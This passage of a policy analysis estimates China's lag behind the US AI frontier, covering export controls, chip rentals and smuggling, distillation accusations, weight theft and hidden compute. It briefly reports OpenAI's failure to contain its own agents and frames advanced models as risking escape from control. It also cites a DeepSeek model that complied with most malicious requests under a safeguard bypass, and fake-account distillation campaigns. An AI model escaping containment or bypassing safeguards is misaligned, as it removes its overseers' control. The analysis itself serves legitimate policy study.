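Even the gap in months depends on how it is measured. Epoch found that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months from January 2026, or eight points. It compares those eight points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch also revises scores as test results come in, and raised its score for DeepSeek-V3.2 from 144.6 in one edition to 146.5 in a later one. At the pace of the American frontier over the following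 months, that revision equals nearly two months of progress.

Most estimates use release dates, which probably understate the lag. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 but didn't release it until April 2025. ChinaTalk argues that American companies often keep their best models internal for months while Chinese companies release theirs quickly, so it adds about two months to the lag. A government deciding whether it can safely slow down should care about the internal models, because a critical attempt could begin before any public release.

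Bloomberg Intelligence, a research arm of the financial news company, put the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3%. Weeks later, however, the best Chinese model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and the best American model scored 65, a gap of 28%.

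Some of that jump reflects new American models. But Artificial Analysis had also changed its tests, and the percentage gap depends on how hard the tests are. If two models score 95 and 90 on an easy test, the weaker one is about 5% behind. On a harder test the same two might score 60 and 40, a gap of 33%. A leaderboard of nearly solved tests will therefore show a small gap however many months separate the models.

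The lag also varies by field. GLM-5.2 reached the top of a global ranking for agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software over many steps, while Chinese models were behind overall. ChinaTalk calls this perhaps the most worrying field for safety, because a model that can program on its own could help build its successor. If so, a general index may overstate the lag in the field that matters most for safety.

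Comparing open-weight and closed models is a rough substitute for comparing countries, because most leading Chinese companies publish their weights and most leading American ones don't. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported Mozilla's September estimate of the gap between open-weight and closed models as a gap between China and the United States. But such comparisons leave out closed Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

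### The nine-month figure

In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* warned that Chinese developers could fall up to nine months behind if American companies' new defenses against distillation slow them further. It names no source for the nine-month figure. The article starts from Mozilla's September estimate that open-weight models were three to six months behind. It also cites Epoch's estimate that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind, a Reuters report that chip restrictions had delayed Zhipu, and a Bloomberg report that Asian data centers had spare capacity after the United States tightened its rules.

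The Reuters report, published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, relies on anonymous sources. Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November. One source expected the new chip rule to push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later, and also blamed the delay partly on defenses against distillation. Adding a delay of at least two to four months to a lag of six or seven months gives eight to 11 months, so nine months is a plausible guess for Zhipu's lag.

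It is less convincing as a forecast for China, because the country's lag depends on its leading developer. Zhipu's delay would matter little if DeepSeek or Alibaba released something better in the meantime. Zhipu released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that November and says the model performs as well as others several times its size.

### Renting chips abroad

For years, American law let Chinese companies that couldn't import Nvidia's best chips rent them over the internet from data centers in countries such as Malaysia. The Commerce Department says it wants to stop companies from getting around the export controls this way, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*.

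The US Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule took effect on November 19, 2026, and The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) describes its main provisions. Sellers need a license to send advanced chips to any data center worldwide that will give companies based in China and other restricted countries access to more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. This limit applies to the combined power of linked data centers. Most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a license, although companies based in the United States can avoid this by meeting reporting requirements.

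On the same assumptions as the earlier examples, 750 H100s would take about five months to repeat a training run the size of R1's and about 13 months to reach 10^25 FLOP. A Chinese company could therefore still rent enough chips for experiments and modest models, but too few to train a flagship model in a timely way. Data centers that already serve such customers on a larger scale have until February 17, 2027, to get permission to continue. The department will decide case by case, so the rule could turn out strict or lenient.

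Chinese developers differ a lot in how much they would lose from US curbs on overseas computing. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), the consultant Paul Triolo says that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centers, while others train on a mix of Nvidia and Chinese chips. A source told Reuters that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all access abroad, and that Chinese data centers couldn't make up for the loss. That might delay its next flagship, Kimi K4, until around the middle of 2027.

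Longer intervals between releases raise the average lag even if each new model is as good as it would have been, because the frontier keeps moving while Moonshot's latest model stays the same. That model is three months old on average when releases are six months apart and six months old when they are 12 months apart, so doubling the interval from six months would add three months to Moonshot's average lag.

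Moonshot is already trying to rent more capacity in Europe. Before the rule, Nvidia had set a looser condition, telling data center operators to get at least 51% of their business from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. An operator could have met that condition while renting nearly half its chips to Chinese developers.

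Access to rented chips helps explain how companies like Moonshot stayed close to the US frontier under the controls. It probably doesn't explain most of China's position, because the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that the top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting rented chips.

### China's own chips

Huawei is China's most important maker of AI chips, which it sells under the name Ascend. One of its largest known data centers is at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. A November 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page estimates that Horinger has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

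Epoch AI estimates the computing capacity of data centers from satellite images, cooling equipment and company statements. Its *Huawei Horinger* page lists the site's capacity as equivalent to 19,000 H100s in June 2025 and 81,000 in August 2026, with about 104,000 likely by the end of 2026 and 141,000 projected by early 2028. Horinger has grown quickly, but its expansion will soon pause for about a year until the next building is ready, while the largest American sites keep growing.

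Even so, 81,000 H100-equivalents are plenty for a single training run. If Huawei's chips worked as efficiently as H100s, Horinger could repeat R1's run in under two days. A run the size of GPT-5's, which Epoch AI tentatively puts at 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, would take about 24 days. In practice, both runs would take longer. Epoch describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy, badly documented and unstable, and expects developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

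A country with a small fraction of America's computing power can still make an outside attempt, because it can concentrate enough of that power in one place for a very large model. But it can't match the Americans in everything else that needs chips, such as running thousands of experiments and serving customers at the same time.

Huawei can't easily catch up by building more chips, because it lacks the fast memory that each one needs. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable fast memory in 2026 and gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Multiplying these ratios gives Nvidia roughly 200 times Huawei's total computing power. For 2028, Epoch expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much memory and get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, which would still give it about 100 times Huawei's total.

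Chinese developers are moving to domestic chips. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026). At their advertised speed, the chips would give DeepSeek about as much computing power as all of Horinger County has now.

It is harder to tell whether anyone has trained a leading model entirely on Chinese hardware. The food-delivery company Meituan says it trained LongCat 2.0, released in June 2026, without any Nvidia chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether Meituan's account of training a trillion-parameter model on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese chips is technically plausible. Triolo expects that it will become clear in 2027 whether such systems can sustain long training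 runs at close to Western performance.

### Doing more with less computing

Chinese companies have made very good models with fairly small training runs. Epoch estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Grok 3, which xAI released a month later, took almost 90 times as much and scored about the same. Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, used only about 45% more than R1 but scored about nine points higher. R1 and K2.5 were both below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, was probably above it, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^25, but scored about three points lower than K2.5.

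Efficiency is not a distinctly Chinese advantage. In August 2025 OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which used slightly more computing than R1 and got about the same score. Grok 3 may simply have been inefficient. Anson Ho of Epoch sees little reason to expect companies with few chips to find efficient methods faster than companies with many, since finding them takes experiments that require chips. ChinaTalk agrees, and adds that Chinese inventions also spread to American companies.

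A developer that follows others can also be efficient because it knows which ideas work and doesn't have to pay for all the leader's failed experiments. It can buy training data more cheaply a few months later, and distillation helps further. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow. That estimate rests largely on work by the Institute for Progress, which expects a sixteenfold advantage in computing to produce a lead of about 13 months.

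eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reported in January that China's technology leaders were tempering expectations of catching up with the US. At a conference in Beijing that month, Lin Junyang, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, gave a Chinese company a 20% chance at best of overtaking OpenAI and Anthropic within three to five years. He said American companies could devote huge amounts of computing to research, while Alibaba used most of its own to meet customers' needs. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, thought the gap might be widening.

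Six months later, their companies' models looked closer to the frontier than before, which counts against Tang's worry, at least for the first half of the year. Lin's forecast was about overtaking, and nothing since then contradicts it. A shortage of chips for research would hurt a company much more if it were trying to take the lead than if it were following closely.

### Many competing companies

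*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the American frontier as mostly a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while dozens of Chinese companies build competitive models. These include Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and the phone maker Xiaomi. Gul thinks this makes China hard to beat because no one company's failure would stop its progress.

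Competition could shorten the lag, because the lag depends on the best Chinese model at any moment, and when more companies release models, it is more likely that one of them has recently done well. But the companies also split a small supply of chips and money. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. If the Chinese government merged them, it could train larger models but would lose the variety that Gul values.

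For a US decision on consolidation, the number of Chinese developers may matter as much as their lag. The earlier example assumed three outside attempts, each with an 8% risk. If ten Chinese developers reached the critical level within about a year of each other, at the same risk each, the combined risk from those attempts alone would be 57%. But perhaps few will get that far, since training costs keep rising and the restrictions on renting will probably hit smaller companies hard.

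### What the controls changed

The controls made computing more expensive for Chinese developers. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that Chinese companies pay about 60% more for it than they would without sanctions. RAND argues that such costs slow a whole industry but seldom prevent any particular training run, because a company can usually gather enough chips for one important project. This fits the record quite well, since Chinese companies kept producing strong models but trained them with far less computing than the largest American runs used.

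Anthropic, which competes with these companies, calls the controls "incredibly successful" in its essay on 2028 and attributes the small lag to talent, loopholes and distillation. That may be right, but it makes the claim hard to test, because even a short lag, which would otherwise count against the claim, can be explained by China finding ways around the controls.

Chinese developers may also trail American ones because they have less money. Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Congress in April 2026 that both export controls and limited capital hold Chinese companies back. The AI Futures Project cites reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips in 2025 as American companies did. Some of that difference would exist without export controls, but Chinese companies may also have spent less because they couldn't buy the chips they wanted.

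If a sixteenfold advantage in computing accounts for a 13-month lead, each doubling accounts for a little over three months. Removing a 60% price increase would let Chinese companies buy 1.6 times as much computing with the same money, which by this very rough calculation would shorten their lag by about two months. The real effect could easily be larger, because the calculation leaves out chips that Chinese companies could not legally buy at any price.

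The export controls didn't stop Chinese developers from following the US frontier within a year or so, and the lag didn't grow steadily as the rules got stricter. But nobody knows what would have happened without the controls. Chinese companies with free access to Nvidia's chips might have caught up by now. They might also have given Huawei less business, which would have left China more dependent on American technology.

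The rental rule could provide better evidence than the last four years have. It threatens Moonshot and Alibaba more than companies that train mainly in China. If the next models from Moonshot and Alibaba arrive late and DeepSeek's don't, the loss of rented chips would be a likely reason, as long as the crackdown on distillation affects all three companies about equally.

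## Shortcuts for outsiders: distillation, stolen weights and open models

An outside developer with few chips can save a lot of work by using a model someone else has trained. It can train its own model on that model's answers, steal the weights, or download weights the owner has published.

In distillation, a developer's model learns part of a stronger teacher model's ability, mainly on the kinds of task the developer's questions cover. The developer still needs chips and a decent model to start from, and it has to repeat the process whenever a better version of the teacher comes out.

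Someone who steals a model's weights gets the whole model at once and can remove its safeguards with further training. But the weights don't contain the training data, the code or the record of failed experiments, so the thief would still have to work out how to build the next model. Open weights give everyone a similar starting point for free, though the best open models are usually a few months behind the frontier.

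### The accusations of 2026

Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. American developers object when competitors secretly distill the developers' models in violation of the terms of use. Lichtenberg (2026) describes a long-running debate over where standard practice ends and fraud begins.

The most detailed accusation by a company is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). Anthropic says that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributes over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It says that it used account data to trace activity to particular researchers at DeepSeek, and that account data also matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

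Outsiders can't check Anthropic's accusation, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. OpenAI, another competitor, told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models. Just Security treats this as corroboration. The Jamestown Foundation found Chinese research papers that openly discuss distilling Western models, including for military use. The papers show interest in the method, but not what any company did. None of the three companies had responded when TechInformed reported the accusation.

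On September 8, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US federal cybersecurity agency, published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It adds Alibaba, StepFun and Zhipu to the three companies Anthropic had named, and says the six extracted billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Zhipu alone took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

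The agencies' strongest claim is that distillation is the core of how these companies develop AI. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but scale alone is weak evidence. DeepSeek says it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and ten billion tokens would be less than 0.1% of that. Distilled answers could still matter much more than their volume suggests, because developers usually use them in the later stages of training, where a small amount of good data can improve a model a lot.

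Some details in the advisory are also inconsistent. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August. Later versions of V3 might explain why GPT-5 is on the list, but they wouldn't explain the dates. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download. The agencies may well have good intelligence, but these details are a reason not to treat every item as established.

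China's commerce ministry replied that the agencies' charges had no factual or legal basis and threatened countermeasures, according to The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*. The same article reports a further accusation by Anthropic in September, that Moonshot had secretly passed almost 300,000 of its own users' requests to Claude through 5,380 fake accounts, presented the answers as Kimi's, and later used them for training. Anthropic accused DeepSeek and Xiaomi of similar conduct.

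### The dispute over Kimi K3

On July 22, six days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. A day earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had warned that the government would consider sanctions on companies that stole American intellectual property. *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reports both statements.

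Some public evidence supports the accusation. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, found that K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. This suggests that K3's training data contained a lot of text from Claude, but it doesn't show which version of Claude, or whether Moonshot collected the text deliberately. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions one distillation case involving a model of the Fable or Mythos class, which fits the accusation. The joint advisory later repeated the charge about Fable.

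Moonshot executive Huang Zhenxin had already denied on July 21 that K3 was a distilled model. He credited its performance to a new architecture (李, 2026, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*). Moonshot says its structural changes made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as K2. Dean Ball of OpenAI attacked K3 because he thinks open models reduce the returns on frontier research, but he conceded that distillation couldn't account for its performance. His view deserves some weight because blaming distillation would have suited his employer.

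The timing raises another doubt. K3 appeared soon after Fable, and a model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes months to train, so Fable could probably have helped only with the last stages. NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* quotes a pseudonymous commentator who claims, without proof, that Moonshot was testing K3 internally by April or May. OpenAI's Greg Brockman thought it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had used his company's models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. Shen's (2026) *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* reports that other researchers complained that the government had offered no evidence.

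Kratsios also accused Moonshot of using restricted Nvidia chips. If that is true, the chips could explain some of what people attribute to distillation. K3 probably learned something from Claude's answers, but nobody has shown publicly that it would have been much worse without them.

### How much distillation contributes

To measure how much distillation contributes, a company would have to train the same model with and without the distilled data. No Chinese developer has published such a comparison for a flagship model trained on the outputs of American models, but smaller experiments give some idea of the effect.

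The best-known comparison is DeepSeek's own, in its 2025 paper on R1. DeepSeek trained two versions of a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. It trained the first by having it attempt problems and reinforcing the successful attempts, and this version solved 47% of the problems in a hard mathematics competition. It trained the second on examples that R1 had generated, and that version solved 72.6%. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples for the second kind of training, so even the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek could have helped a lot if DeepSeek chose them well.

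Distillation was clearly the better method for a small model with a much stronger teacher. But DeepSeek also concluded that going beyond the frontier may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues found that models trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its style well enough to impress human raters, but hardly narrowed the gap to ChatGPT on tasks that the training examples didn't cover. Those models were weak by today's standards, but the White House made a similar point in an April 2026 memo. It conceded that distilled models may not fully match the originals, though they can look competitive on selected tests (reported in New Kerala, 2026).

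ChinaTalk's estimates imply that following American developers saves Chinese ones about seven months. That is a rough upper limit on the benefit of distillation, because followers also gain from published ideas and cheaper data. Anthropic's forecast of a longer American lead doesn't help separate these effects, because it also depends on chip controls.

It is also unclear how much the United States can restrict distillation. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubts that the government's plan will worry Chinese labs. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, told a Senate committee that companies have had mixed success in detecting misuse and must weigh prevention against easy access for customers (Toner, 2026). A merged project would face the same trade-off as long as it sold its models to the public.

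### Stolen weights

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five security levels commonly used in the field, each of which is meant to stop attackers up to a certain strength.

| Level | Strongest attacker it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
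| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, one year, $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach level 5, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies.

The leading companies don't publish independently audited ratings on this scale, so their position in 2026 is partly guesswork. The security standard that Anthropic adopted in May 2025 for its most capable models is meant to stop most criminal groups, but not sophisticated insiders or states that target the company specifically, which puts it at roughly level 3 at best. OpenAI's failure to contain its own agents in July 2026 was a different kind of problem, but it also gives little confidence in the company's security.

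As of early December 2026, no frontier company is publicly known to have lost the weights of a leading model to an intruder. The known cases are leaks by people who had legitimate access. In 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's first Llama model, which Meta had shared with selected researchers. In 2024 an employee of one of the French company Mistral's customers leaked an older Mistral model. Thieves have also taken technical knowledge. In January 2026 an American jury convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers for the benefit of China.

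A successful theft might never become public, so the lack of a confirmed case doesn't prove much. But the distillation accusations provide a little indirect evidence against theft by the accused companies. A company that already had Claude's weights would have no reason to open thousands of fake accounts to ask Claude questions, so if Anthropic's account is right, Moonshot and MiniMax probably didn't have them. Chinese intelligence agencies could still have the weights, since they might not share what they steal.

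### One target or several

In the critic's earlier example, a thief had a 70% chance of stealing from at least one of three companies and a 50% chance of stealing from a single project. The usual objection is that a single project would attract more determined attacks, because attackers would have more to gain.

Suppose the three companies are seven months ahead of foreign developers, a merged project would be 12 months ahead, and a theft reduces the lead to zero. If the chance of theft is 70% with three companies and 50% with one project, the country keeps a lead of 2.1 months on average with three companies and six months with one project. The merged project does worse only if its greater value pushes the chance of theft above about 83%, or above 70% if merging doesn't lengthen the lead.

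The objection therefore fails if the merged project has good security. It is more convincing if the project stays at level 3, because a state that made the theft a top priority would probably succeed. Merging also takes time, and the half-built project could become valuable before anyone had secured it.

Under the narrow version of centralization, if a central project did the pre-training and then gave its weights to more than five private companies, thieves would have at least six targets instead of one. The project could avoid this by keeping the weights on its own computers and letting the companies adapt the model there, but the companies would then lose some independence.

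### Open weights as a starting point

Open weights don't have to be stolen, but running a large model still takes a fair amount of equipment. At one byte per parameter, K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 35 of them just to hold the model, or 18 if the user compressed it to half a byte per parameter. Few individuals have that many chips, but a small company could easily rent them.

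Adapting an open model can be far cheaper than building one. DeepSeek reported spending $294,000 on the training that turned V3 into R1, compared with about $5.6 million on V3's final training run. If computing was proportional to cost, turning V3 into R1 took around 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Someone who downloaded V3 could have done similar work while staying far below the EU's threshold, though it would have slightly exceeded the MIRI draft's limit on further training.

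Open models can also spread weaker safeguards. Anthropic reports that a US government testing center found a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. This result measures the danger from misuse and provides little evidence about whether a more capable model would escape control. But it suggests that a country can't assume outside developers who copy its models' abilities will also copy its safety work.

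A consolidation regime could forbid its own developers to publish weights, but it couldn't recall existing copies or stop foreign companies from publishing theirs. Anthropic observed in May that Chinese labs seemed to be keeping their best models private. Two months later, Moonshot decided to offer K3 as an open model, which goes against that trend. If an outsider ever published a model at the critical level, many groups could make attempts with it.

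### Whether outsiders slow down when the leader does

Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's alleged campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The agencies add that MiniMax used Anthropic's programming tool for its own software work. Both claims suggest that followers find the newest American models very useful, but they don't show how fast the followers would move without them.

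A pause by the leader also wouldn't remove this help at once, because outsiders could go on learning from the leader's existing models until they caught up. A simple model shows how long that might take. Suppose outsiders working alone would advance at a fraction a of the frontier's normal pace, and the help they get from the leader shrinks in proportion to the remaining gap. If they start L months behind, they reach the paused leader after

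L × ln(1/a) / (1 − a) months,

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the leader also cut off all access to its models, they would need L/a months. The table shows both results for a lag of seven months.

| Outsiders' own pace | Leader pauses but keeps selling access | Leader pauses and cuts off access |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7.8 months | 8.8 months |
| 50% | 9.7 months | 14 months |
| 30% | 12 months | 23 months |
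| 10% | 18 months | 70 months |

A one-year pause would therefore preserve the lead only if the outsiders' own pace was below about 30%, or below about 58% if the leader cut them off. Nobody has measured that pace. Moonshot's work on architecture and Ball's concession about K3 suggest it isn't very low for the best Chinese companies. Zhipu's delayed flagship suggests losing access hurts, although it was also losing rented chips at the time.

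Cutting off access would be expensive for companies that depend on selling it, and wouldn't affect models that are already open. Stealing the weights would end the lead immediately, however slowly the outsiders were progressing on their own. The thief might not know how to build the model's successor, but could use the stolen model to help with the research, so this might not hold them back for long.

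Outsiders' dependence on the leader would still slow them after they caught up, because they would have nobody to follow. Suppose the critical level is 12 months of normal progress beyond the current frontier. If nobody paused, the leader would reach it in a year. If the leader stopped indefinitely but kept selling access, outsiders who progress at 50% of the normal pace on their own would need about 34 months, and those who progress at 80% would need about 23. The pause would delay the first critical attempt by roughly one to two years, but a foreign developer would make that attempt.

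## Smuggled chips and hidden data centers: how large a secret program could be

The foreign developers in the last example release their models, so anyone can follow their progress. Outsiders would have to judge a secret program mainly by how many chips it could have. Hidden compute means AI chips that a monitoring body does not know about or cannot locate. Nobody can count those directly, but the number of chips already smuggled into China shows how many can go missing.

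### How many chips smugglers have moved

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate equals about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

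A smuggled chip has to leave a legal supply chain and then reach a buyer in China. Epoch AI models each step separately, and the two totals should roughly agree.

The diversion model starts from indictments and news reports, which allege that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing in 2024 and 2025. Two cases account for nearly 90% of that total. American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, and reporters found a large gap in the records of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out Nvidia chips. The model discounts allegations that may be false or exaggerated, then scales up the rest to account for undetected smuggling. Its median estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

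The resale model multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then adds an allowance for chips that never pass through a dealer. Its median estimate is 700,000 chips, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The final figure averages the two models, giving more weight to the diversion model. The average has a narrower range than either model alone, which is justified only if their errors are largely independent. Several cases appear in both models, so the true uncertainty is probably wider. Earlier estimates from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and from ChinaTalk are somewhat lower but well within the range. This agreement is weak support for the figure, because ChinaTalk built on the think tank's figures and Epoch AI borrowed part of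 its method.

### Why the detection rate matters so much

Epoch AI counts between half and all of the alleged Supermicro diversion, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. The middle of both ranges plus the smaller cases, minus a typical 20% for inaccurate reports, comes to about 150,000 H100-equivalents. The estimate of total smuggling depends on what share of it these cases represent.

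| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total |
|---|---|
| 80% | 190,000 |
| 25% | 600,000 |
| 10% | 1.5 million |

This rough calculation nearly reproduces the range of the full diversion model, so most of the uncertainty comes from this one assumption. Epoch AI's central value of 25% rests on comparisons with tax evasion, where authorities detect about 25% of cases, and corporate fraud, where they detect about 33%. It expects chip smuggling to be easier to detect than some other illegal trades, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. That is reasonable, but it isn't a measurement. (The text gives a range of 10% to 80%, while a footnote gives 10% to 60%. A rate of 60% would imply 250,000.)

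C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched public records for restricted Nvidia chips. It found 56 chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, and 50 shipments to Hong Kong and China worth $13.4 million between 2023 and 2025. At the price the universities paid, those shipments would contain around 440 chips, bringing the total to about 500, or roughly a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate.

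C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade. They show that chips kept arriving, but not whether the uncounted chips number in the thousands or the hundreds of thousands. The buyers' identities may be more informative, since most of the institutions had ties to the Chinese government and defense industry.

Prosecutors have brought more cases since Epoch AI's cutoff. In August 2026 Taiwan charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager, over the sale of 130 servers with advanced Nvidia chips to Chinese customers, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). More prosecutions could mean more smuggling or better enforcement, so they don't show whether smuggling is rising or falling.

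### The missing Megaspeed chips

The Megaspeed case shows that even chips with a known buyer can be hard to account for. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Smuggling or incomplete records could explain the gap of about 50,000. Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing, and Nvidia said in December 2025 that its own review had found no diversion, according to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*.

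The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In June 2025 its agents inspected the company together with Singaporean officers, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, but its *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), published on November 17, mentions no charges against Megaspeed.

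According to The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, shipping records show that more than $800 million worth of equipment containing Nvidia chips went to Megaspeed in the eight months after Nvidia's chief executive was scheduled to meet Megaspeed's chair in July 2025. Nvidia was supposed to have stopped selling to the company by then. Nvidia says the Commerce Department had given it permission, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*.

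In December 2026 reporters used corporate filings to trace some restricted chips to three Chinese companies with ties to Megaspeed's former head. The companies had acquired nearly 400 servers, according to *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang*, by Zhao, Wee and colleagues. Most contained H100s or H200s, and 28 contained newer Blackwell chips. Servers of this kind usually hold eight chips, which would make about 3,200 chips in total. Even if all of them had come from Megaspeed, they would account for only 6% of the gap.

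Most smuggled chips are probably not in a secret program. Chinese law doesn't forbid their sale, so dealers can look for customers fairly openly, and a smuggled chip may be running in a well-known data center. A secret state program could also use chips that China bought legally or made itself. The smuggling estimate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on hidden compute. But it suggests that governments can lose track of hundreds of thousands of chips, even when nearly all of them come from one company that keeps sales records.

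### What satellites and electricity records can find

Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts and turn almost all of it into heat. The cooling equipment is large and looks out of place on a fairly small building, so satellites can usually identify a site of this size. Much smaller sites look like ordinary commercial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones.

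Koopmanschap and Barten base this on a single test of a program that classifies satellite images. The program found every data center in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed the four smaller ones. They caution that one public study can show that detection is possible at 10,000 H100-equivalents, but not how small a site anyone could find. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller ones.

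Electricity use also gets less informative as sites shrink. A 2023 study cited by Koopmanschap and Barten estimated that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to check one by one, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Many factories use large amounts of power around the clock, so high power use alone doesn't identify an AI site.

These limits apply to sites that nobody is trying to hide. If a government hid one, Koopmanschap and Barten think other countries couldn't rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. They admit they haven't studied deliberate concealment in much depth.

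Koopmanschap and Barten use ownership records to estimate the maximum size of a hidden site. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, they attribute 1.1 million to China without naming the owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million chips unaccounted for.

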